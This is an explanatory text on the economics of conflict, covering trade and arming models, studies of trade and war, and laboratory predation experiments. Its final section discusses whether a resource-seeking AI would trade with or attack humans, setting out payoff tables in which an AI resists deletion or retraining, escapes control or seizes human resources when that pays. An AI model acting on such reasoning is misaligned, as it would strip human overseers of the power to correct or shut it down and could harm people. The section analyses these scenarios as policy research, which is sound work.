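The last column shows that the ordinary gains from trade remain. They are very small near the autarky price, because a country gains little by trading at prices close to its own. But arming rises in step with the price from the start, so a small rise above 0.571 does more harm than good.

In standard trade theory, a small country with secure property and no other distortions cannot lose by trading freely. When property is insecure, both rivals may gain from a barrier to trade, but Skaperdas and Syropoulos note that the barrier must be in place before they arm. Suppose the world price is 1.33 and the rivals arm lightly because they expect an embargo. Once armed, each could raise its consumption from 0.749 to 0.808 by trading, so both would want to lift the embargo. If they foresee this, they will arm heavily from the start.

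Trade also changes the balance between unequal rivals. In autarky, each country's arming depends on its own labour, secure land and tastes. Under trade, both countries face the same prices and so arm equally, provided each has enough labour. Skaperdas and Syropoulos describe this as levelling the playing field.

The same model can describe rival groups within one country. Garfinkel and Skaperdas use it to explain the "resource curse", the tendency of many countries rich in oil or minerals to grow slowly even when export prices are high. A higher price gives the groups more to fight over. Garfinkel and Skaperdas also cite work by Mehlum and colleagues suggesting that the curse depends on governance, since countries that have settled who controls the resource do well from it.

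### Rivals who trade with each other

The two countries in that model sold to the rest of the world. In *Insecure Property and the Efficiency of Exchange* (2002), Skaperdas and Syropoulos ask whether rivals should trade with each other after dividing contested land. They compare a limited settlement, in which the sides only divide the land, with full exchange, in which they also trade land, labour or finished goods. In both cases the sides arm first and then bargain, and if the talks fail they fight for all the contested land.

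Once the sides have armed, exchange can only help them. But when they expect it, they arm more. Applying the formulas to the land and labour in the last example, with two identical sides, gives these results:

| | Labour spent on arms | Consumption each |
|---|---|---|
| No arms | 0% | 0.841 |
| Limited settlement | 15% | 0.743 |
| Exchange | 33% | 0.621 |

Under a limited settlement, a side with more arms can obtain only more land, and each extra piece raises the output of its own labour by less than the last. Under exchange, the sides in effect bargain over everything they will make together, including the product of labour that neither could have seized, so a stronger bargaining position is worth more. Identical sides gain nothing from trade, so expecting exchange only leads them to put more resources into arms.

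Sides with different resources can gain from trade. If they split the land equally but one has 1.8 units of labour and the other 0.2, trade raises their combined output by 8 percent if their arms stay the same. Skaperdas and Syropoulos find that both sides are more likely to prefer exchange when their resources differ greatly, when less of the land is contested, and when land matters more in production. In the last case, most of the value is in dispute even under a limited settlement, so exchange adds less to the stakes. When only one side prefers exchange, a limited settlement is more likely because both sides must consent to trade.

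Feudal manors in Europe were nearly self-sufficient when land and life were insecure, and Britain removed internal barriers to trade while developing unusually secure property rights. This pattern fits a model in which secure property encourages trade, but it would also appear if growing trade had created the demand for better courts.

### Trade as a reason to avoid war

The opposing view is that trade brings peace. In the eighteenth century, Montesquieu called peace the natural effect of trade, because two nations that trade come to depend on each other. They would lose that trade in a war, which makes a settlement more attractive.

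Suppose two sides dispute a prize of 100 and each expects 40 from fighting. Settling saves 20, so they can misjudge each other somewhat and still reach a deal. Suppose they also trade, and war would cost side 1 another 20 and side 2 another 10. Fighting is then worth only 20 to side 1 and 30 to side 2, and settling saves 50. If they split that saving equally, side 1 gets 45 of the prize and side 2 gets 55. Trade makes war less attractive to both sides, but the side that depends more on trade gets a smaller share of the prize.

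The contested-land model leaves this effect out, because its rivals divide the land without a war and keep their access to world markets. The two theories are also about different outcomes, so trade could make war less likely while leading the rivals to spend more on arms.

Martin, Mayer and Thoenig (2008), in *Make Trade Not War?*, argue that trade's effect on war depends on whom a country trades with. In their model, disputes arise by chance, and each country negotiates without knowing exactly how the other would fare in a war. Talks are more likely to succeed when both countries would lose more by fighting. Trade between the two raises that loss, but trade with other countries lowers it, because each can replace its opponent's goods and customers more easily. In the last example, if trade with others cut the losses from 20 and 10 to 4 and 2, settling would save only 26.

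They tested this on data for 1950 to 2000, with 223,788 yearly observations of pairs of countries. They counted militarised disputes, which range from displays of force to wars with at least 1,000 military deaths. A dispute initially reduced trade between the opponents by more than 35 percent in their preferred estimate, and that trade took about 17 years to recover fully. Trade with other countries hardly changed.

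Martin and colleagues estimated how trade affects disputes using trade figures from four years earlier, with controls including distance, alliances, democracy and past disputes. They then calculated how likely a dispute would have been in 2000 if trade had stayed at its 1970 level. The results are for countries less than 1,000 kilometres apart.

| Trade in 2000 | Probability of a dispute |
|---|---|
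| Actual levels | 4.46% |
| Trade with each other as in 1970 | 4.81% |
| Trade with other countries as in 1970 | 3.41% |
| Both as in 1970 | 3.67% |

On these estimates, three decades of globalisation raised the probability of a dispute between close neighbours by about a fifth. The effect was much smaller for countries between 1,000 and 2,000 kilometres apart and tiny beyond that. Martin and colleagues suggest that the effect weakens with distance because distant countries have fewer quarrels that could escalate.

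The evidence that trade with third countries makes disputes between two countries more likely is stronger than the evidence that trade between the two prevents them. When Martin and colleagues compared each pair of countries only with itself over time, the first effect remained but the second disappeared. They attribute the disappearance to poor trade records for countries in conflict, which would make a real effect harder to detect.

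Other researchers dispute the first effect too. A review published by the Cato Institute cites some studies that find less conflict between countries that are more open to the world. One possible reason is that a war with one country can scare off business from other countries, though Martin and colleagues found little sign of this in their trade data.

More recent work finds a larger benefit from trade between the two countries. According to *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, Ling Feng and colleagues estimate that doubling trade between two countries reduces their probability of militarised conflict by roughly 30 percent. Martin and colleagues calculated that a 154 percent rise in trade relative to GDP between a typical pair of close neighbours lowered their probability of a dispute by only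 about 7 percent. The two studies measure trade differently, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap is wide enough to cast doubt on any single estimate.

Economic interdependence has also failed to prevent war. Skaperdas and Syropoulos recall that before the First World War, many observers thought Britain and Germany traded so much that war between them was impossible.

### Arming against enemies and friends

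Wars are rare, but nearly every state spends money on arms, so economists can also test the theories against military budgets. Garfinkel, Syropoulos and Yotov (2019), in *Arming in the Global Economy*, model countries large enough that their arming affects the prices at which they trade. A country that seizes part of a contested resource leaves its rival with less. If the rival uses that resource to make its exports, the country will pay more for its imports.

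An extreme case shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose two countries each have 100 units of secure resources and contest another 100, with m = 1. Each is far better at making one of two goods, and people in both countries spend half their income on each good. Without trade, each country puts 25 units into arms. With trade, each specialises and consumes half the total output of each good, however they divide the contested resource.

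If neither country arms, together they produce 150 units of each good, and each consumes 75 of each. If one seized the whole contested resource with a token force, it would make almost 200 units of its own good while its rival made 100, and it would consume about 100 units of its own good and 50 of its rival's. For people who value the two goods equally and want a balanced mix, that is worth about 71 units of each, less than the 75 they consume when neither country arms, so neither gains by arming.

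In the full model, trade between enemies reduces their combined arming but does not necessarily end it. If the two countries have very different mixes of capital and labour, one may arm more as the other arms less, and the country that arms less can end up worse off than without trade.

The effect reverses when two similar rivals sell the same good to a friendly third country. Each gains when the other has less to sell, because a smaller supply keeps the price higher. Opening trade with the third country therefore leads both rivals to arm more.

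Garfinkel and colleagues looked for this difference in data from the years around the end of the Cold War, using an existing list of strategic rivalries. Countries that traded more with their rivals had lower military spending, while those that traded more with friends had higher spending. The result held up in several checks for whether military tension was affecting trade instead of the reverse. It is still only suggestive, as they acknowledge, because governments that expect trouble may both cut trade with a rival and increase their military budgets.

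Trade can also affect arming in other ways. In a 2018 model that Garfinkel and colleagues describe, trade raises both countries' incomes, which leads both to produce more arms, and the smaller country gains some power relative to the larger. They also cite a model by Bonfatti and O'Rourke in which one country can block imports that its rival needs for arms. In that model, growing dependence on imports can affect whether the rival attacks first, much as an expected loss of strength did in the model of preventive war.

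### The effects of cutting trade

Economists have recently begun to include the risk of war in the large models they use to estimate the effects of tariffs. In *Trade in the shadow of war*, Thoenig (2024) combines a gravity model, which predicts trade from the size of economies and the costs of trading between them, with a model of negotiations that can fail. In the combined model, a change in trade policy affects both incomes and the probability of war.

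Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig (2025), in *The Fragmentation Paradox*, apply this approach to the United States and China. The opportunity cost of a war, which depends on trade, determines both how likely a dispute is to escalate and what each side would concede to prevent war. They find that decoupling, a deliberate reduction in trade with China, could bring geopolitical benefits but also raise the risk of escalation, because both sides would have less reason for restraint.

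The earlier bargain over a prize of 100 shows how both can be true. If the sides stopped trading, side 1 would no longer have to concede the larger share and would get 50 instead of 45. But settling would save 20 instead of 50, so a smaller misjudgement of the other side's strength could lead to war. Both sides would also lose the ordinary gains from trade, whether or not they fought.

In *Can sanctions deter wars?* (2026), the same three economists examine Russia and Ukraine. Ukraine reduced its trade with Russia after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. They estimate that this made a war less damaging to Ukraine's economy but also more likely. The policy may still have been reasonable, since a country that expects an attack anyway has good reason to limit the damage.

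These results depend on the negotiation model as well as the trade data. Mayer and colleagues calculate the probability of war from what each side would lose, so they assume that leaders take lost trade into account. If leaders care mainly about territory or staying in office, decoupling would change the risk of war less than the model predicts.

The fear of war also reduces trade before any fighting starts, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. Aizenman, Desbordes and Saadaoui (2026), in *Bilateral Conflict Risk and Trade*, find that both armed conflict and hostility over trade substantially reduce trade between two countries, while routine diplomatic quarrels have no effect. They estimate that worsening relations over the past decade have put about $334 billion of trade at risk, half of it between the United States and China. If Martin and colleagues' theory is right, losing that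 trade would make future disputes between those countries harder to settle.

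## Laboratory groups that could produce, steal or trade

Cause and effect are easier to separate in a laboratory, where experimenters can decide who owns what, who moves first and how effective attacks are, and then pay people according to the results. Most of the experiments in earlier sections matched one subject or team against another. With larger groups, experimenters can also study how many people choose to steal, who pays for protection, and whether people can agree to leave one another's goods alone.

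### Producers, predators and a protector

In *Anarchy in the Laboratory (and the Role of the State)*, Duffy and Kim (2003) had groups of ten Pittsburgh undergraduates play 30 rounds of a game based on Grossman and Kim's work. In each round, every player chose to produce or to prey on producers. Producers also chose what fraction of their time, d, to spend guarding. The instructions used neutral labels, such as "Type A" for a predator. A producer who spent no time guarding made goods worth $6, so a group could make $60 per round if everyone produced and nobody guarded.

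The computer averaged the producers' guarding, and the producers shared equally whatever the predators did not take. The earnings of the two types were then in the ratio

$$\frac{\text{predator's earnings}}{\text{producer's earnings}} = \frac{\theta(1-d)}{d}$$

Duffy and Kim set the offence effectiveness θ at 3.4, which strongly favours attack. A player always earns more by producing if d is 0.8, but if d is 0.7, a player earns more by preying unless at least seven of the other nine players prey.

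In equilibrium, seven players are predators and earn $0.60 each. The other three are producers, who spend 70 percent of their time guarding and earn $0.41 each. A predator who switched to production would earn only $0.57. The group earns $5.40 of a possible $60.

Other groups had an eleventh player, called "the agent" in the instructions, who acted as a protector. The protector chose d for all the producers and announced it before anyone decided whether to prey. The protector earned the same as a producer, so should have chosen 80 percent. Everyone would then produce and earn $1.20. The table shows averages for the last ten rounds.

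| Group | Time spent guarding | Predators out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction without a protector | 70% | 7 |
| Session 1 | 70% | 7.1 |
| Session 2 | 29% | 8.5 |
| Session 3 | 68% | 6.8 |
| Prediction with a protector | 80% | 0 |
| Session 1 | 79% | 0.4 |
| Session 2 | 80% | 0.1 |
| Session 3 | 78% | 1.2 |

Two of the three groups without a protector ended close to the equilibrium, although 17 of the 30 players in these groups were still switching between preying and producing in the last ten rounds. Of the rest, 11 preyed in all ten rounds and 2 produced in all ten.

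In the second group, producers guarded too little, so preying was nearly always the better choice. In rounds 8 and 30 everyone preyed and nothing was produced, which Duffy and Kim compare to Hirshleifer's amorphy. Yet over the last ten rounds the group earned 15 percent more in total than it would have in equilibrium. Two producers who guard for 30 percent of their time make goods worth $8.40, compared with $5.40 in equilibrium, although eight predators take all but about $0.26 of them.

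The protectors took about ten rounds to find that 80 percent stopped most predation. All three later tried 70 percent again, hoping that everyone would keep producing and earn $1.80. Each time, between four and eight players switched to preying.

The protector raised average earnings for the whole experiment from $28.60 to $34.95. The equilibrium predictions imply a difference of almost $20. The actual difference was smaller partly because the protectors needed time to learn, and partly because the unprotected groups guarded less than predicted and so produced more.

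Duffy and Kim conclude that a state helps by preventing people from free-riding on one another's defence. But under their rules, producers had no reason to free-ride, because all producers in a round earned the same even if one guarded less than the others. The protector's advantage was that it could publicly set the level of defence before anyone chose to prey. As in the earlier example of the owner and the thief, defence deters best when the thief can see it before acting. Duffy and Kim suggest a further test in which the protector could only recommend a level of guarding.

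The experiment's design also prevented the protector from raising taxes for its own benefit, so the results do not show whether people can trust a protector who is strong enough to rob them.

### Changing the effectiveness of attack

Duffy and Kim used only one value of θ, but Carter and Anderton (2001) varied it in *An experimental test of a predator–prey model of appropriation*. Subjects alternated between defence and offence and met a different opponent each time. The defender first divided an endowment between production and defence. The attacker saw this choice and then divided an endowment between production and predation.

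Theory predicts that as attack becomes more effective, attackers will first use none of their resources for predation, then all of them, and then only part. In the earlier example of an owner with 100 goods, suppose the thief has 20 units to use. At θ = 0.1, the owner deters the thief with 10 units of defence. At θ = 1, deterrence would take too many units, so the owner builds about 25 and the thief attacks with all 20. At θ = 5, the owner builds only 5 units, and the thief takes 90 of the goods with just 9. So few goods are left that further attack would use up more than it would gain.

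Carter and Anderton report that behaviour moved clearly and substantially towards the predicted outcomes over eight periods, mostly in the first few. The experiment is a fairly demanding test because the theory predicts that attackers will cut their spending at the highest values of θ, which someone who assumed that better weapons lead to more fighting would not expect.

### Paying for security in advance

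Boyce and Bruner also ran an experiment based on their model of shared security, in which people contribute to security only if they can do so before deciding how much to fight. In *Voluntary Contributions to Property Rights* (Bruner and Boyce, 2013), each of 56 subjects received $10 per round. Each dollar spent on production returned $5, which others could take. Subjects could also spend money on appropriation, which protected their own output and took other people's, or on security, which protected everyone's.

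Some subjects made all three choices at once. Others first contributed to security, saw the total, and then divided what they had left. Everyone played both in pairs and in groups of four, with new partners each round.

If both members of a pair put $3 into security, each has $7 left. A member who then moves $1 from production to appropriation takes a seventh of the other's $35, or $5. The dollar would have earned the same amount in production, so neither gains by fighting. If each had put only $1 into security, the first dollar spent on appropriation would take a third of the other's $45, or $15.

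The table shows the percentage of the endowment that went to each use, with predictions rounded to whole dollars.

| Group | Security: predicted, observed | Appropriation: predicted, observed | Production: predicted, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, all choices at once | 0, 2 | 50, 54 | 50, 41 |
| Fours, all choices at once | 0, 2 | 80, 63 | 20, 28 |
| Pairs, security first | 30, 10 | 0, 42 | 70, 47 |
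| Fours, security first | 20, 11 | 40, 47 | 40, 39 |

Subjects contributed almost nothing to security when they made all their choices at once, and more when they could commit first. But pairs contributed only a third of what the theory predicted, and they still spent heavily on fighting.

Most of that fighting follows from subjects contributing too little to security. If both members of a pair contribute the observed average, the model predicts that each will put about 36 percent of the endowment into appropriation, not far below the observed 42 percent. For groups of four, it predicts 55 percent, compared with an observed 47 percent. In both cases, subjects responded fairly sensibly to the security they had.

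Contributions also fell during the experiment, while fighting increased. Bruner and Boyce note that contributions commonly decline in public goods experiments, and suggest that letting subjects talk might help. Pairs that had not yet played in groups of four contributed about 50 percent more than pairs that had, so earlier heavy fighting may have discouraged the experienced pairs.

The increase in production is less certain than the increase in contributions. For pairs, one of the two statistical methods Bruner and Boyce used showed only a marginally significant rise in production.

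### When theft costs nothing

In all these games, a thief had to give up time or money. In Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson's *Exchange, Theft, and the Social Formation of Property* (2010), subjects could specialise, trade and take one another's goods for free, so nobody could make theft unprofitable merely by raising the cost of an attack. A researcher who worked on this line of experiments describes the usual setting in *Chat Transcripts from Property Experiments* (Economist Writing Every Day, 2023). Players make goods and earn cash according to how many red and blue items end up in their own houses.

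Some groups nevertheless came to respect property without outside enforcement. Kimbrough and colleagues found that this happened when people formed groups, understood what they could gain from trade, persuaded the others that everyone would benefit if they stopped stealing, and then refrained from stealing themselves. Kimbrough and colleagues agree with the philosopher David Hume, who argued in 1740 that property is a convention.

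In further versions, subjects could buy private protection, which on average made outcomes worse. People still trying to establish a convention may do better to spend their effort persuading one another.

In *Learning to respect property by refashioning theft into trade*, a related experiment, Kimbrough (2010) first simulated the economy with software agents that followed simple rules of thumb. The simulations reproduced human behaviour when property was protected but not when theft was free, because in five of six sessions the human subjects invented a convention of "mutual taking". Each took goods from the other and let the other take goods in return, as a form of trade. Once Kimbrough made this convention available to the software agents, they adopted it and again behaved like the human subjects.

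Muthoo's model takes the rule of respecting each other's goods as given, whereas these subjects had to invent their own rule. It would be a mistake to count every item they took without payment as theft.

In *Historical Property Rights, Sociality, and the Emergence of Impersonal Exchange* (2008), Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson placed subjects in three villages that had to trade for a good available only abroad. Groups with a history of unenforced property rights were less able to build the personal relationships that this trade required.

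The philosopher Robert Nozick argued that people without a state would join protective associations, from which a minimal state could emerge. *Anarchy, Groups, and Conflict* (2012) tested part of this idea with subjects who could use a commodity to earn money, plunder others or protect themselves. Some could also form groups and pool their resources. The option to form groups did not increase cooperation and may have made conflict worse, since a group that can defend its members can also attack outsiders more effectively.

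Clear property rights may matter less when the parties can bargain, since people can sometimes agree on how to use something before they agree on who owns it. Bar-Gill and Engel (2016), in *Bargaining in the Absence of Property Rights*, tested whether people need perfect property rights to reach efficient agreements and found that these rights had only a limited effect on efficiency.

### Why people overspend in some contests

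Abbink reported that subjects who compete for a fixed prize regularly spend more than the equilibrium predicts. Experiments with production do not show the same general pattern. Durham and colleagues' subjects armed less than predicted, and Duffy and Kim's producers guarded less than predicted. Bruner and Boyce's pairs spent more than predicted on fighting, but their groups of four spent less than predicted when they made all their choices at once.

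People may overspend because they enjoy winning. In the earlier contest for a prize of 200, each side arms with 50. If winning is worth an extra 40 to each side, they behave as if the prize were 240 and arm with 60. This could also explain why overspending is less common when subjects divide their output in proportion to arming, since nobody wins outright.

Spite also raises arming in the fixed-prize contest, again from 50 to 60 if each side would give up 20 cents to make its rival a dollar poorer. But at m = 1 the payoffs are the same in the two-sided production model, so spite should increase arming there by just as much. Spite alone therefore cannot explain why the overspending disappears.

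Simple mistakes can raise average spending when people should spend little and lower it when they should spend a lot, because no one can spend less than nothing or more than everything they have. In Bruner and Boyce's experiment, the predictions for appropriation, given the observed contributions to security, are 36, 48, 55 and 71 percent. Subjects spent 42, 54, 47 and 63 percent. They spent more than predicted where the prediction was low and less where it was high, as one would expect if some of them chose almost at random. Four averages are too few to establish this, and caution or a wish to cooperate could also explain the low spending in groups of four.

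Small mistakes also do little harm to the side that makes them. In the contest for 200, a side that arms with 60 instead of 50 loses less than 1, while its rival loses about 9. Overspending can therefore persist despite the harm to the rival.

### How far the results apply outside the laboratory

The sums of money in these experiments were small. In Duffy and Kim's equilibrium, a predator who switched to production would have lost three cents. Bruner and Boyce's subjects took home $22 on average, and their earnings depended on one randomly chosen round out of 20. Larger stakes might make people choose more carefully, but would also make breaking an agreement more tempting.

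Players also recovered immediately from their losses. When everyone in Duffy and Kim's second group preyed in round 8, they earned nothing but started round 9 with as much time as before. A village that grew no food for a year might not survive. Stolen goods passed to the thief undamaged, and no player could conquer another or seize the means of production. In McBride and Skaperdas's experiment, by contrast, a fight could remove the loser for the rest of the match, and players usually chose to fight when the match was likely to continue.

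Students in one country may not behave like people elsewhere. Campos-Ortiz, Putterman, Sutter and others compared subjects from several countries in a game with theft. Those from countries with more trust, or where people felt safer, were less likely to steal at first and put more into production. Those from countries with better political institutions gave more support to compulsory taxes that protected property. The rules of the game also affected how subjects behaved, so national culture alone did not determine it. But even in a game with no government, subjects bring expectations from having lived under one.

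These experiments often have few independent groups. Duffy and Kim had 63 subjects but only six groups, three with a protector and three without. Players in the same group respond to one another, so one group that starts badly, as their second did, can greatly affect the average.

Field studies can show how people protect property when the stakes are large. Boyce and Bruner describe irrigation in fifteenth-century Valencia, where farmers along a canal took water in turn. Each had a reason to watch the farmer before him, because he could not start until that farmer had finished. A council of farmers could punish anyone who wasted water. Unlike Bruner and Boyce's subjects, these farmers dealt with the same people repeatedly and could punish one another.

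Another of their cases is the Slaughter oil field in Texas, where oil could flow from one owner's land to another's. More than a hundred owners failed to agree to run the whole field jointly, but they formed 28 smaller units. By 1975 they had drilled 427 wells along the boundaries, at a cost of $156 million, to pump in water that kept the oil in place. The wells cost less than 3 percent of the estimated profits from the field. The owners committed heavily to security in advance, although they also had American courts to enforce their contracts. Bruner and Boyce consider such field studies valuable but mostly anecdotal, because researchers cannot observe everything each person spends on production, conflict and protection.

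The theory predicted the direction of changes in the experiments better than the amounts. People preyed less when a protector announced strong defences first, contributed more to security when they could commit to it in advance, and fought more in larger groups. But contributions were far below the predicted amounts, and they did not fall in larger groups as predicted. The predictions were most accurate for groups with a protector who had set guarding at 80 percent. Each player then earned more by producing than by stealing, regardless of what the others did, so nobody had to guess how many others would steal.

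## Would a resource-seeking AI trade or take?

The subjects in these experiments wanted goods because the experimenters paid cash for them. An AI agent, a system that plans and acts by itself in pursuit of a goal, may seek resources whatever the goal. Computing power, energy and money help with goals as different as proving theorems and selling shoes. Steve Omohundro set out this argument in 2008, and Nick Bostrom later developed it under the name *instrumental convergence*.

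The argument describes a tendency with exceptions. An agent that can fully achieve its goal with what it has gains little from more resources, and an agent may care how it gets resources as well as how much it gets. Even an agent that wants as much as possible still has to choose between buying resources and seizing them.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Salib and the philosopher Goldstein argue that whether an AI would trade or take depends partly on the law. They think that present law gives AIs and humans reason to attack each other, and that both sides would do better to trade if AIs could own property, make contracts and sue. The argument depends on how AIs behave and does not require them to be conscious.

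### A prisoner's dilemma under present law

Salib and Goldstein's argument applies to AIs that can anticipate what others will do, have goals that partly conflict with human ones, and are moderately powerful. A moderately powerful AI has some chance of escaping human control but would run a serious risk in an open conflict. Humans can control a weaker AI whatever its goals, while a much stronger one may face no threat from humans and have no need to trade with them.

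The next premise is that an AI is legally the property of the company that made it, which may delete or retrain it at will. Suppose an AI's goals overlap with its owner's by 40 percent, and a replacement's would overlap by 80 percent. The owner then has good reason to replace the AI, and an AI that foresees this has reason to resist. Since police and governments would support the owner, the AI also has reason to disable them.

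Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between two players, "AIs" and "humans". Each side can attack the other or ignore it. An attack is anything meant to permanently stop the other side from pursuing its goals, so switching off the AI counts. The AI's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000; 1,000 | 5,000; 0 |
| **AI ignores** | 0; 5,000 | 3,000; 3,000 |

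If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Humans face the same payoffs, so each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Each ends up with 1,000, although each would have had 3,000 if they had left each other alone.

Only the order of the payoffs matters, but it depends on assumptions about the conflict. Salib and Goldstein assume that an attack can capture resources, that it destroys some value, and that attacking is better than waiting to be attacked. They acknowledge that different payoffs would lead to different games. For example, if a lone attacker got only 2,500, neither side would want to attack a peaceful rival.

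Threatening the AI with punishment would not help, because it already expects to be deleted. A right not to be deleted might help a little. In the next table, humans must respect this right but can still make the AI work mostly for them.

| | Humans exploit | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000; 1,000 | 5,000; 0 |
| **AI obeys** | 1,500; 3,500 | 3,000; 3,000 |

Now humans exploit the AI and the AI obeys, since rebelling would bring it only 1,000. But this peace is fragile. Suppose a lone attacker in the first table got 3,999 instead of 5,000. The AI would need more than 1,000 to obey, and humans would need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting the AI to leaving it alone, but they would have only 3,999 to divide. No version of the right could satisfy both. Humans also lose something whenever they respect the right, so the AI has reason to doubt that they will.

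### Many small trades

Both sides can gain from a contract, unlike a right not to be deleted. Suppose a seller can deliver goods to a buyer, and each must decide whether to honor the contract. The buyer's payoff is listed first.

| | No enforceable contract | Enforceable contract |
|---|---|---|
| Neither performs | 1; 1 | 1; 1 |
| Only the seller performs | 5; 0 | 2; 2 |
| Only the buyer performs | 0; 5 | 2; 2 |
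| Both perform | 3; 3 | 3; 3 |

Each party does better by cheating, whatever the other does, unless they have a contract. A party that breaks the contract has to pay damages and legal costs, so each does better by keeping it.

No court could enforce a promise between humans and AIs not to attack each other, because a successful attack might leave no court or plaintiff. But a court could enforce a contract in which an AI designs a vaccine in exchange for computing time. The AI would also need property rights to keep its payment. And it would need the right to sue over damage, since otherwise people could get better terms by threatening to destroy it.

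A single trade brings each side only 3, far less than the 5,000 from a successful attack. But the two sides can trade repeatedly, whereas an attack ends their dealings. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001. Salib and Goldstein therefore arrive at this table:

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000; 1,000 | 5,000; 0 |
| **AI trades** | 0; 5,000 | over 5,000; over 5,000 |

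Peace is now an equilibrium, because neither side gains by attacking a rival that intends to trade. Mutual attack is still an equilibrium, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge, so each side must judge what the other will do. If trade is worth 5,001 to the AI, it should trade only if it is at least 99.9 percent sure that humans will do the same. The required confidence falls to 50 percent if trade is worth 6,000, and to 17 percent if it is worth 10,000. Trade must therefore be worth well over 5,000 for peace to survive much distrust.

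Salib and Goldstein suggest granting the rights early, while humans could still dominate AIs. Humans would be giving up something valuable, which would be better evidence of their intentions than a promise.

The count of 1,667 trades leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just require more trades, but an endless series of trades is worth only 3/(1 − δ) today, where δ is the discount factor from one trade to the next. This exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. At 0.999, the whole series is worth 3,000, so no number of trades would be enough. The condition is easier to meet when trades are frequent. The annual discount factor must be above about 0.80 with one trade a day, and above about 0.993 with one a month.

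The model also assumes that a side that attacks after many trades ends up with 5,000 in total, as if it lost its earnings from them. If it keeps those earnings, only future trades give it a reason to hold back. Past trades could make an attack more tempting, since they leave the other side with more to take.

Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. In India, cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict. In a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. However, none of these traders could have seized everything the other side owned, which is the main temptation in the game between humans and AIs.

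### The risk of getting caught

The risk of getting caught gives an AI of roughly human ability a simpler reason not to steal. *The case for AI property rights*, an online essay last revised in January 2026, considers an AI that wants only paperclips. If it had property rights, it could work, invest its wages and buy paperclips. It might prefer to turn the whole world into paperclips, but a failed revolt could leave it unable to get any more.

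Suppose an AI could steal 100 units, with a 40 percent chance that humans would catch it and shut it down. It would gain 60 on average, but a shutdown would also take away its property and future earnings, so the theft is worthwhile only if those are worth less than 150. An AI that owns nothing and expects deletion has little to lose, while one with a business worth 1,000 would lose 400 on average to gain 60. Property also makes smaller penalties possible, because a court can fine an AI that has money.

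This deterrence weakens as the AI gets better at avoiding detection. If the chance of being caught fell to 5 percent, the theft would be worthwhile for an AI with less than 1,900 to lose. People also refrain from theft for other reasons, such as conscience and the wish for others' respect. An AI might have no such motives, so laws that work well among people might deter it less.

### Whether humans would keep the promise

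Humans write the laws, so they could grant AIs property rights and later revoke them. Salib and Goldstein reply that humans would lose valuable trade by doing so. They point out that foreign companies and non-citizens usually cannot vote, yet few governments tax them so heavily that their property rights become worthless.

But treating humans as a single player hides the possibility that the people who seize property are not the ones who lose the trade. In one of Salib and Goldstein's historical examples, Portuguese inquisitors targeted wealthy Jewish merchants and took their assets. This badly damaged Portugal's trade, but the king and the nobles could do little to stop it. A company or government that could confiscate an AI's wealth might likewise keep the proceeds while everyone else suffered most of the losses.

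### If AIs grow stronger and richer

Humans who expect AIs to become more powerful have a reason to attack while they can still win. Salib and Goldstein think that this incentive would undermine a right not to be deleted, but that rights to trade avoid the problem because both sides gain from trade.

The earlier example of preventive war suggests that trade helps less than this. There, the declining side attacked if its chance of winning was about to fall by more than 5.6 percentage points. If peace also gave that side trade worth a fifth of the disputed goods in each period, and war would end that trade, the threshold would rise only to 7.8 points. The rise is small because the rising side, once stronger, can offer a smaller share of the disputed goods, so the declining side keeps the benefit of trade for only one period.

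Salib and Goldstein would therefore limit what AIs can do with their rights. AIs would have no right to improve themselves without human oversight, to copy themselves freely or to keep their abilities private. The law could also forbid them to buy weapons or political influence, and require them to report how they use computing power. Penalties would depend on how much a violation helped an AI escape control, since the violation might do no immediate harm. These rules would slow the shift in power only if humans could still enforce them against the stronger AIs.

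AIs might come to own nearly everything without breaking any rules. This need not make humans poor. If humans' share fell to 5 percent of an economy that had grown a hundredfold, they would have five times as much as before. But they might be unable to defend it. In the earlier production model, a side with 5 of 100 units of resources ends up with about 17 goods at m = 1, but only about 3 at m = 4, where fights are more decisive.

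Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI could use its wealth to become strong enough to attack safely. They reply that a moderately powerful AI without rights would attack anyway, so at worst the rights delay the conflict. Delay could still be harmful, because humans might have won the earlier fight. Suppose humans would win that earlier fight half the time. If it is certain to happen without rights, they face a 50 percent chance of defeat. Granting rights is then safer even if it creates a 30 percent chance that an AI eventually becomes unbeatable and attacks. But if the chance of a fight without rights is only 40 percent, the chance of defeat falls to 20 percent, and withholding rights is safer. The reply depends heavily on the premise that conflict is almost certain under present law.

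### If AIs stop needing human work

Trade also requires humans to have something to sell. AIs might first buy land, computers and other resources, but once they had bought what they wanted, humans would have only their work to offer. Salib and Goldstein argue that AIs could still want human work even if they were better than humans at every task.

Their argument uses comparative advantage, which here depends on what each side gives up to do a task. Suppose an AI and a group of humans can each make designs or repair computers:

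| | Designs per hour | Repairs per hour | Designs given up for each repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Human | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The AI has 100 hours of computing time and needs 20 repairs. If it does the repairs itself, they take 2 hours, and it makes 9,800 designs in the remaining 98. If it pays humans 2 designs per repair, it makes 10,000 designs and keeps 9,960. The humans work for 10 hours and receive 40 designs, when they could have made only 10 in that time. Both sides gain, even though the AI is faster at both tasks.

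Comparative advantage guarantees gains from trade whenever the two sides give up different amounts to do the same task and trading uses few resources. But those gains are only relative to leaving the other side alone. Suppose the humans use electricity that could run the AI for another 5 hours. If the AI seizes it and loses their help, it has 105 hours, spends 2 on repairs and makes 10,300 designs. That is 340 more than it gets by trading, so seizing the electricity is better for the AI unless the attack reduces its output by more than 340 designs.

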